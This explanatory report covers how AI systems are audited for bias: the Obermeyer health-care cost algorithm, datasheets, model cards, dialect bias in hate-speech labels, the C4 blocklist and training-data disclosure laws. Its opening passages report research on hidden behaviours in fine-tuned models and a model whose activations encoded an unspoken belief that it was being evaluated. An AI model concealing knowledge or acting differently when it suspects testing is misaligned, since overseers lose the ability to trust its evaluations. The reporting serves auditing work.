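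Removing features can also hide a problem instead of solving it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge and found that most of them appear to hide it. Something similar could happen with bias, so the edited model needs its own counterfactual tests, with prompts that the developer did not use when making the edit. They also found that reading neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder, helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models.

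### Reading internals in late 2026

The newest tools describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards closer reconstructions. The descriptions can reveal what a model has inferred about a user, including gender or occupation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also revealed cases where the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being evaluated, which its output did not mention.

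An auditor could use both abilities to check whether a model has inferred from a résumé without a name that the candidate is a woman, and whether it has recognised the résumé as a test. However, the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. A description that mentions gender also does not show whether gender affected the decision. To test that, the auditor still has to change the résumé or the activations and see whether the decision changes.

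Researchers disagree about how much further this can go. Cammarata argues that earlier pessimism came from misreading old image models. In one of them, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but ordinary design improvements raised the share to 99% or more. If large language models are similar, auditors could study the neurons directly, without a second model to untangle them.

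Two leading interpretability teams are putting practical problems first. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Anthropic's team has done much the same. Lindsey says one reason for the shift is that written reasoning is becoming less valuable, which makes tools that inspect activations more urgent. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

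## Records of data selection and target choice

A model can use its inputs exactly as its builders intended and still be unfair because of what they chose to predict or whose data they collected. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. Its bias came from the target label, so although it was not a deep network, a deep network trained on the same label would have learned the same bias.

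Health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so an algorithm gives each patient a risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the use of one such algorithm at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

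### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, including self-reported race, the algorithm's scores, insurance claims and health records. Each step of their audit needed a different combination:

| What they compared | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Health of patients with equal scores | Scores, race, health records | At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8 |
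| Costs of patients with equal scores | Scores, race, later claims | At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the next year and White patients $4,995 |
| Costs of patients with equally many chronic conditions | Race, health records, claims | Black patients cost $1,801 less per year |
| New models trained on different targets | All of the above except the original scores | Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions |

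The gap in health also appeared in laboratory results and vital signs. At equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses do not fully explain the gap.

The algorithm's target was a patient's total medical costs in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients generated lower costs than equally sick White patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that costs were lower because poverty makes care harder to reach, even for people with insurance, and that mistrust and doctors' own biases also contributed.

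In the notation of the study, a score R is free of this kind of bias with respect to an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where E is the average. This was roughly true when Y was cost and false when Y was health. Suppose, for example, that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a White patient and $1,500 on a Black patient. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the same score, $6,000, to a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. Making the model more accurate cannot help, because it has no errors left to remove.

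A comparison of selection rates would have missed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients and favoured them by the disparate impact ratio. The algorithm looks unfair to Black patients only when an auditor compares selection with need, which requires health records as well as scores and race.

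### What the 46.5% measures

Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that removing the gap in health would have raised Black patients' share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The estimate comes from a simulation in which they swapped a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, incorrectly describe the increase as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

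The exchange uses conditions that patients turned out to have, which are unknown when a model makes its predictions. It also replaces each White patient it removes with a Black patient, even if an equally sick White patient was also left out. The 46.5% figure therefore measures how large the gap was, but it is a poor forecast of what a new target would achieve. The retrained models are a better guide to that. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost raised Black patients' share from 14.1% to 26.7%, and predicting only avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, gave 21.0%.

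When the model predicted chronic conditions instead of cost, the highest-risk 3% of patients accounted for a smaller share of all costs (12.1%, down from 16.5%) but a larger share of all active chronic conditions (14.8%, up from 10.5%). Which share matters more depends on the programme's purpose and can't be determined from the data.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the main finding on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Outsiders cannot rerun either analysis on the real records, which are confidential, but Obermeyer and colleagues published their code and a synthetic dataset.

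Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they saw extra information about the patients they were asked to consider. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each level of risk.

### What an explanation would have shown

The algorithm's inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs. A faithful SHAP report would probably have ranked past costs and serious diagnoses near the top, because they predict future costs well. The report would have been accurate, and most of it would have looked medically sensible. Using an interpretable model instead would not have changed this, because the weight it showed for last year's spending would have been just as accurate and looked just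 as unremarkable. A counterfactual test of race was impossible because race was not an input.

An explanation would not cover the choice of target, as with the model trained on human ratings of job candidates. Whether predicted cost is a sensible measure of need depends on the hospital and its patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional evaluation of validity would not have helped either, because it would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity and passed the model.

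An explanation could still have given an auditor a lead. If two patients had the same four conditions but one spent $8,000 last year and the other $6,000, the attributions would trace the second patient's lower score to lower spending. An auditor who knew that some groups get less care for the same illness might then have suspected bias. But that knowledge comes from outside the model, and confirming the suspicion takes the same comparison of health at equal scores that Obermeyer and colleagues made without using explanations. Attribution would be more useful after that comparison. Begley and colleagues' method, for instance, could assign each input a share of the difference in average scores between equally sick Black and White patients.

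### What a datasheet would have recorded

A written record covers choices that come before the model. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions, much as electronic components come with datasheets that list their operating characteristics. The questions cover the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Nobody has published such a datasheet for the health-care algorithm's training data, but the study contains enough to sketch some answers:

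| Question, shortened | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| **Motivation:** What was the dataset created for? | Paying for care. The manufacturer reused it to find patients with complex needs |
| **Composition:** What does each instance represent? | One patient's insurance claims over a year |
| **Composition:** Is there a label or target? | Total medical costs in the following year |
| **Composition:** Does the dataset identify subpopulations? | By age and sex. Race is not an input |
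| **Collection:** How was the data acquired? | From claims, so it covers only care that patients received |
| **Uses:** Could anything about the data lead to unfair treatment? | Costs understate the needs of people who get less care |

The answer about the target is the important one. With that single line, any reader can question whether cost is a fair stand-in for need, even without access to the model. The last answer would settle the matter, but only a manufacturer that already understood the problem could write it.

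None of the datasheet's answers measures the harm. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not meant to prove what a dataset contains or to demonstrate construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it stands for. They add that it may contain enough information to reveal a lack of validity, and this one would have done roughly that.

There is also reason to doubt that a record alone would have changed anything. Cost prediction was already well known in the industry. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients generate less health spending than White patients with the same needs. People could have connected these facts, but the algorithm was still in use across the country when Obermeyer and colleagues measured the consequences.

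Ragnedda and Ruiu also want audits to identify who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered, to name the proxies, and to justify each one as a measure of the underlying goal. Otherwise, they argue, an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. A list of rejected alternatives would be especially useful because an auditor could test them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a method called AEquity to compare candidate targets for this same task, and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased one. The method requires data on chronic conditions as well as costs, so a manufacturer with only claims data might find it hard to apply.

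### What a model card would have recorded

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a model card as a one- or two-page document covering a trained model's intended uses, performance measures, underlying data and ethical considerations. The card's most distinctive part is its test results, which are broken down by group and by combinations of groups, such as race and sex together.

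Even these results could have hidden the health-care algorithm's bias. If the card had reported how well the scores matched costs, it would have shown average costs of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients in the top 5% of scores, with no sign of bias against either group. A card that compared the scores with chronic conditions instead would have revealed the bias. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to explain their choice of measure and to choose one that reflects real-world effects, so a conscientious developer might have noticed the problem. But their list of prompts has no separate entry for the target label, and a developer could have written "identifies high-risk patients" under intended use without mentioning cost.

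Combinations of groups matter because totals for single groups can hide discrimination. Mitchell and colleagues describe a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women in hiring. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were all White and the factory workers were all men, so the figures for women and for Black people looked fine even though Black women had no chance of a job.

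### Who is in the data

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. According to a summary by Gebru and colleagues, the programs were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% for darker-skinned women.

Whether a test reveals such a gap depends on the composition of the benchmark, the set of faces used for testing. Suppose a program misclassifies 33% of darker-skinned women and 0.5% of everyone else. If darker-skinned women make up 2% of the benchmark, the overall error rate is

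0.02 × 0.33 + 0.98 × 0.005 ≈ 0.012

or 1.2%, which looks excellent. If they make up 25%, it is 8.6%. The program is the same in both cases. Reporting errors separately for each group avoids this, but only if the benchmark has enough faces to measure them. Among 1,000 faces, 2% is only 20 people, and an error rate of 33% measured on 20 people has a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 54%.

A datasheet can reveal this problem in advance. Gebru and colleagues wrote a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs released in 2007. It lists 77.5% of the subjects as male and 83.5% as White. These figures come from a later study that paid crowd workers to label the faces, because the original release had no demographic data. The datasheet also gives shares for women (22.5%) and Black people (8.5%), but not for Black women. If race and sex were unrelated in the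 collection, Black women would make up about 1.9% of it, but the listed figures allow any share from zero to 8.5%.

A dataset's composition is a much weaker guide to the errors themselves, so an auditor still has to measure error rates directly. A small group may be easy to classify, and a large one may have blurred photographs or bad labels. A shortage of Black and female patients, for example, did not fully explain the chest X-ray networks' unequal errors. Changing the composition would not have fixed the health-care algorithm either, since adding Black patients would only have added records with misleadingly low costs.

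### How fully people fill in the records

Many dataset records are empty. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, as of March 2023. Only 30.9% had a dataset card with anything in it, although those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up 2.1% of the text.

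More recent evidence is better, at least for popular datasets. Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, checked 602 papers that introduce datasets against the 30 fields of Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing data. On average, the papers covered 64% of the fields. For 88 papers whose entries people had verified, the coverage of some fields that matter to a bias audit was:

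| Field | Papers that document it |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 85 (97%) |
| Biases | 68 (77%) |
| Social impact | 61 (69%) |
| Demographics of the annotators | 38 (43%) |
| Personal or sensitive information | 26 (30%) |
| Period of collection | 24 (27%) |

The sample favours widely downloaded datasets, so the average dataset is probably worse documented. But the count excludes anything recorded outside the paper, such as on a dataset card. Coverage may rise soon, because the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required Croissant's responsible-AI fields for dataset submissions in 2026.

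Documentation often doesn't link a model to its datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) found dataset information in only 39.35% of the automatically generated lists of models' components it examined. An auditor who starts from a deployed model may therefore not learn which datasheet to read.

A completed field can also be uninformative. *AI Data Development* (2025) proposes a scorecard that awards a point for a clearly stated purpose, which the health-care algorithm could easily have received. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes a collection of hate speech from four countries. Its documentation described the collection only as a whole but was otherwise exemplary. A reader could not have inferred that annotators of the Kenyan part agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13).

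Language models could fill in more fields. The best system Arda and colleagues tested cost about 13 cents per paper, but it scored only 0.66 out of 1 on the field for biases. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they want a dataset's creators to think about the questions, ideally before collecting any data. Automated systems also cannot report a problem that the creators never wrote down.

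### Whether records help people notice problems

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets in an experiment with 23 machine-learning engineers. She asked them to plan a face-recognition system that would help a chain of jewellery shops spot repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. All received 171 sample photographs, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be White. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Those engineers noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than the others, and relied heavily on the datasheet to work out what the problems involved.

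This is encouraging, but the groups were small, and Boyd's datasheet stated outright that the source of the photographs was heavily male and White. The experiment therefore shows that engineers can use a warning. But a datasheet for the health-care algorithm might have given only the prediction target, leaving readers to work out why predicting cost was unfair.

Noticing a problem also does not ensure that anyone acts on it. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) tested a new model card layout with 23 practitioners. It measured how quickly they understood the cards and which version they preferred, but not whether they chose better models. In the health-care case, the manufacturer began work on a new target after researchers had shown it how much sicker Black patients were than White patients with the same score.

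## Records of annotation and preprocessing

The health-care algorithm learned from a number in insurance claims, but many other models learn from labels that people write, such as "offensive" or "suitable for the job". An auditor of these models needs to know who wrote the labels and what instructions they received. Developers also filter the data before training, and a filter can remove far more text from one group than from another.

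### Labels for tweets in African American English

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets often used to train hate speech classifiers. Crowd workers had labelled the 24,783 tweets in one collection as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the 99,996 in the other as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Twitter accounts typically don't state a user's race, so Sap and colleagues used dialect instead. A program built from 60 million tweets and US census data estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE), which is common among African Americans but not unique to them, or in white-aligned English.

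The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more often annotators had marked it offensive in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the larger one (0.35). These correlations alone don't prove that the annotators were unfair. The smaller collection started from a search for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, and annotators labeled 77% of its tweets "offensive", so it is not a representative sample of either dialect.

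Sap and colleagues then trained a deep network on each collection. The last two rows of the table show how the network trained on the smaller collection responded to other tweets:

| Tweets tested | Output | AAE, or African American authors | White-aligned English, or white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection, not marked offensive by annotators | Flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
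| Larger collection, not marked abusive by annotators | Flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Other tweets, by estimated dialect | Average probability of "offensive" | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Other tweets, by the author's stated race | Average probability of "offensive" | 20.0% | 13.5% |

On the smaller collection, the network classified 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned tweets correctly, so comparing overall accuracy would have wrongly suggested a bias against white-aligned tweets. The false positive rate on AAE tweets was 46.3%, which is possible with so few errors only if annotators marked at least 88% of the AAE test tweets offensive. A classifier can score well on such tweets by calling nearly all of them offensive.

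The false positive rates also depend on the annotators' labels being correct. If annotators wrongly marked a friendly AAE tweet as offensive and the network did too, the network's answer counts as correct. The last two rows avoid this problem, but they depend on Sap and colleagues' stated assumption that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) made a similar comparison with five sets of Twitter data and also found systematic racial bias.

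A list of identity words would miss bias against African American English (AAE). Perspective, a public tool for detecting toxic language, rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although AAE speakers understand the first sentence as harmless. An accurate feature attribution would presumably highlight "ass", but it would not show that the annotators had misread the dialect, so an auditor might think the tool had a sensible reason to flag the sentence.

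### Telling annotators about the dialect

To find out whether the annotators' knowledge mattered, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two collections. Separate groups of crowd workers labelled the tweets under three sets of instructions, with five labels per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its estimated dialect, with instructions to treat this as a sign of the author's race. The remaining group had to consider the author's likely race directly. These were their answers for AAE tweets when asked whether the tweet could offend anyone:

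| Instructions | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% |

The tweets were the same each time, so the difference came from the instructions. Workers were also less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally when they had to consider the author's race (18.0%, down from 26.9%). The drop to 23.2% with dialect information was not significant.

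This is good evidence that the labels depended on what annotators knew, but it doesn't show which labels are right. Some workers may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced, and 75% of all the workers were white. Sap and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much fairer its decisions would have been. The instructions are as important to an auditor as the labels, because annotators can label the same tweets differently under different instructions.

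### Who wrote the text and who judged it

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed a record for text and speech data. Unlike a general datasheet, a data statement concentrates on people and their language. It specifies the language variety, such as African American English or the English of Lagos. It describes both the speakers (the people who produced the text) and the annotators by age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status, and it includes the annotators' relevant training. It also explains why the creators chose the texts and describes the situation in which people wrote or spoke them.

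An honest data statement for the Twitter collections would have had gaps. Their creators could have named the crowdsourcing company and asked workers about their backgrounds, but they had no reliable record of the tweeters' race or dialect. The gaps would still have been useful, because a reader who saw "dialect unknown, annotators' dialect unknown" next to the label "offensive" would have had a reason to run the comparison that Sap and colleagues ran.

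Annotator information is still often missing, as Arda and colleagues found when they checked papers that introduce datasets.

### Five annotators and one vote

Most datasets reduce several annotators' judgements to one label by majority vote. Suppose two AAE speakers and three people who don't speak it label four tweets. The example is invented:

| Tweet | AAE speakers who mark it offensive | Others who mark it offensive | Majority label |
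|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly greeting with a reclaimed slur | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Offensive |
| Threat | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Offensive |
| Mild joke | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | Not offensive |
| Insult that outsiders don't recognise | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | Not offensive |

The vote gives the greeting and the threat the same label and marks the insult as harmless. A classifier trained on these labels would learn the majority group's reading of both dialects.

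Some developers train on soft labels, which give the share of annotators who said yes. The greeting then gets 0.6 and the threat 1.0, which preserves the amount of disagreement. But the greeting would also get 0.6 if one AAE speaker and two others had said yes. An auditor therefore needs each annotator's label and group to see whether the disagreement follows dialect.

The make-up of the panel can matter more than the content of the tweet. Suppose each non-speaker has a 60% chance of marking a certain harmless tweet offensive, each speaker has a 10% chance, and they judge independently:

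| Panel of five | Chance that the majority marks the tweet offensive |
|---|---|
| Five non-speakers | 68% |
| Three non-speakers, two speakers | 30% |
| Five speakers | 1% |

Adding more non-speakers would make things worse, because a larger panel reproduces its members' usual reading more reliably.

Researchers often summarise disagreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

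κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Sap and colleagues' experiment, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time about whether a tweet could offend anyone, and kappa was 0.48. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. Kappa measures how much annotators disagree but not who disagrees with whom. The low kappa of the Kenyan hate speech labels could be due to careless work, vague instructions or different communities reading the same post differently, and each cause has a different remedy. With each annotator's labels, an auditor could check whether annotators from the same community agreed with one another.

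Five labels on one tweet prove little, so the auditor has to pool many tweets. The record should also protect the annotators, such as by identifying them only by code numbers and broad groups. Sap and colleagues let annotators skip questions about gender, age, race and political views.

### When a language model writes the labels

Language models now do some annotation, including in research on bias. For example, studies by Karvonen and Marks and by Arcuschin and colleagues relied partly on labels that a model wrote to find that written reasoning left out race or gender.

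A data statement's questions about age and native language don't apply when the annotator is a model. The record instead needs the model's exact version, prompt and settings, and the results of any comparison with human labels. It should also identify the people who supplied those labels, since a model whose labels match those of five non-speakers of AAE may only have learned their misreading.

Asking the same model five times isn't a substitute for five annotators. The answers vary somewhat, but they share whatever errors the model learned in training, and a majority vote makes those errors look like agreement. Such errors can be large. In Wang and colleagues' toxicity tests, the yes-or-no judges missed most of the unfairness.

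One advantage of model annotators for an audit is that an outsider can rerun the labelling if the same model version is still available. The outsider can run it with and without a note about dialect, or with each tweet rewritten in another dialect. Human annotation cannot be repeated exactly, because the same people would remember the tweets and different people might judge them differently.

### A blocklist for the web

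Labels affect classifiers directly, but large language models first learn from huge quantities of unlabelled text, which developers choose using filters. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which developers used to train language models such as T5. Its creators took web pages collected in April 2019 and removed, among other things, very short pages, placeholder text and pages that a program rated less than 99% likely to be in English. They also removed every page containing a word on a public blocklist.

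This step was no secret. C4's creators had described the filters and published scripts for rebuilding the corpus, and anyone could read the list, which people had first compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes "sex", so a careful reader might have guessed that it would remove medical pages. But the published corpus contained only the pages that survived. To see what had gone, Dodge and colleagues created a version with every filter except the blocklist and compared it with the final one:

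| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before the other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Final corpus | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the remaining text. The removed pages were on average about three times as long as those kept, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

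Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The researchers also used 22 patterns to find mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how much more often each pattern occurred in removed pages than chance would predict. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian" and "gay", had the strongest association with removal. In a sample of 50 pages, they judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these pages were about same-sex marriage or dating. The filter often removed what its creators intended, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary text about gay people.

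For dialect, Dodge and colleagues used the same estimation program as Sap and colleagues and gave each page its most probable dialect:

| Estimated dialect | Pages removed by the blocklist | Share of the final corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| Other English | 7.2% | about 2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |

If staying in the corpus counts as the favourable outcome, the disparate impact ratio for AAE is 0.58/0.938, or about 0.62.

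The 42% may be somewhat too high for the dialect as a whole. The program identifies AAE by its vocabulary, and the blocklist contains a reclaimed slur that is typical of that vocabulary. A page with this word is more likely to be classified as AAE and certain to be removed, so the two measurements aren't independent. Also, the program was trained on tweets, which differ from web pages. Still, removing pages for a word that AAE speakers use among themselves penalises their way of writing.

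The blocklist accounts for only a small part of the shortage of AAE in the final corpus. Adding the removed pages back would raise AAE's share from 0.07% to only about 0.11%. The rest of the shortage must come from the web, the crawl, the program's failure to recognise the dialect, or the other filters. Those filters removed far more pages than the blocklist did, cutting the total from 1.1 billion to 395 million, and Dodge and colleagues did not measure their effect on dialects. The English-detection filter is an obvious one to test next.

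### From changed data to changed decisions

Three separate claims about the blocklist need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence required | State of the evidence for C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers applied the filter | A record of the step | Published description, word list and scripts |
| It changed the data unequally | The data with and without the step | Removal rates of 42% and 6.2% |
| It changed a model's decisions | Models trained with and without the step, or a method that traces decisions to data | Not established |

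Dodge and colleagues write that removing text from and about minorities will directly cause models to perform poorly on such text. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

They also tested a model's answers for ethnic bias, which came closer to examining its decisions. They asked UnifiedQA, a version of T5 further trained on question answering, 294,000 questions that each compared people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with favourable answers and "Arab" with unfavourable ones. C4 had a similar pattern: 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". This gap of 7.5 percentage points was smaller in New York Times articles, at 4.5 points, and absent in Al Jazeera articles.

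Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that this match doesn't establish a cause. The model's preference could also have come from its later training on questions and answers. Testing the explanation would require changing the mix of sources, retraining the model and asking the questions again.

A retraining test of the blocklist would work in the same way:

effect = average gap between dialects with the filter − average gap without it

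The gap could be the difference in false positive rates between AAE and white-aligned tweets after both models are trained in the same way to classify toxicity. Two runs on identical data can produce different gaps, so an auditor would need to average the gap over several training runs for each corpus. Leaving out the blocklist also adds 27% more text, which might change the model regardless of what that text contains. As a control, the auditor could train another set of models on the unfiltered corpus after randomly deleting as much text as the blocklist removes, in pages of similar length.

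A rough calculation shows why few people do this for large models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. Assume chips that sustain 400 trillion operations a second and rent for $2 an hour:

| Model | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 156 billion tokens | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 650 | $1,300 |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 25 million | $50 million |

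At three runs per version, a university can afford the small experiment, but the large one would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers avoid repeating even a single run at that scale. Dodge and colleagues recount that GPT-3's developers discovered after training that a bug had left benchmark questions in the data. Retraining cost too much, so the developers analysed the bug's effect instead. An auditor can run the small experiment and argue that a large model would respond similarly, but this remains an assumption.

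The alternative is to estimate the result of retraining without doing it. Influence functions, one basis for the training-point rankings tried on X-ray classifiers, use the approximation

change in error on case t if document z is removed ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training documents. ∇L(z) lists how the model's error on document z changes as each parameter changes slightly, and ∇L(t) does the same for the decision under study. H describes how these slopes change as the parameters change. It has one row and one column per parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries, and software has to approximate it. A positive result means that the document helped the model with this decision.

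A ranking of training documents cannot include a page that a filter removed before training. Only an auditor who has both the model's weights and the deleted text can calculate ∇L(z) for that page and reverse the sign to estimate the effect of adding it. The approximation also assumes a small change to the data. Adding 30 million pages at once could change the parameters so much that the estimate fails, so the auditor would need to check it against at least a few small retrained models.

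### What developers disclose

Outsiders can do little of this if developers keep their training data secret, and most large developers do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that major developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training data were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The index also introduced stricter indicators and scored new companies, so not all of the fall reflects greater secrecy. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists scores for 13 companies, from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release model weights, scored 32 and 26, so releasing weights didn't guarantee openness about the rest.

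The European Union now requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. One of its stated aims is to help companies that build on these models assess the diversity of the data and, where appropriate, protect people from discrimination. The required details are too broad for that:

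| What an auditor of a filter or label needs | What the template requires |
|---|---|
| Size before and after filtering | One of three ranges, after preprocessing |
| Sources of the text | Names and links for large public datasets, and the top 10% of domains in the developer's own crawl |
| Dialects and groups | Languages, a general description of crawled content, and demographic details of the whole dataset only where readily available, relevant and practicable |
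| Filtering rules | A general description of measures against illegal content |
| Human annotators | A narrative description of the data they labelled |
| Language models used as annotators | The model's name if it gave feedback for training, but nothing if it only cleaned or enriched the data |

For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. C4 would fall into this range with or without the blocklist, and also before most of the filtering. The section on filtering covers illegal content and excludes data selection practices, so a developer might not have to mention a blocklist for legal but offensive words.

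The template works better for public datasets. A developer that relied heavily on C4 would have to name and link to it, and an auditor could then find Dodge and colleagues' results. A developer that crawled the web itself and applied the same blocklist would publish a list of domains, and nobody could calculate a removal rate from that list.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz drew up 242 checks for these summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), but found only five summaries to assess by 12 January 2026. Their *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reports that four passed, the best being Swiss AI's summary for its open model Apertus, and that Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The EU could not yet enforce the rule at that time. Its AI Office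 gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

California's law, in force since January 2026, is closer to what an auditor of preprocessing needs. Developers must state whether they cleaned or processed the data, and why (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Early disclosures have been vague. Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that OpenAI's disclosure lists broad categories such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and user data, and that existing disclosures can't be used to compare effects on different populations. Orr wants developers to explain how and why they made each choice, because outsiders can't contest a decision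 without knowing the reasons for it.

C4 supports this only in part. Its creators had disclosed the blocklist and said it was meant to remove offensive language, but outsiders didn't know its effect on AAE until researchers compared the two versions. A developer could make that comparison before deleting anything and publish the share of text that each filter removes, by estimated dialect and by identity mentioned. Publishing these figures would reveal little about where the text came from, but neither the EU template nor California's list of topics requires it.

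## What audit laws ask for

Rules on training data let outsiders learn how developers made a model, but they don't require anyone to test it for bias. New York City's Local Law 144 and the European Union's AI Act do require bias testing. The New York law requires employers to publish figures on whom their hiring tools select, but it doesn't cover how the tools work. The EU law requires companies to examine their data, document their systems and explain decisions, but the public sees little of this information.

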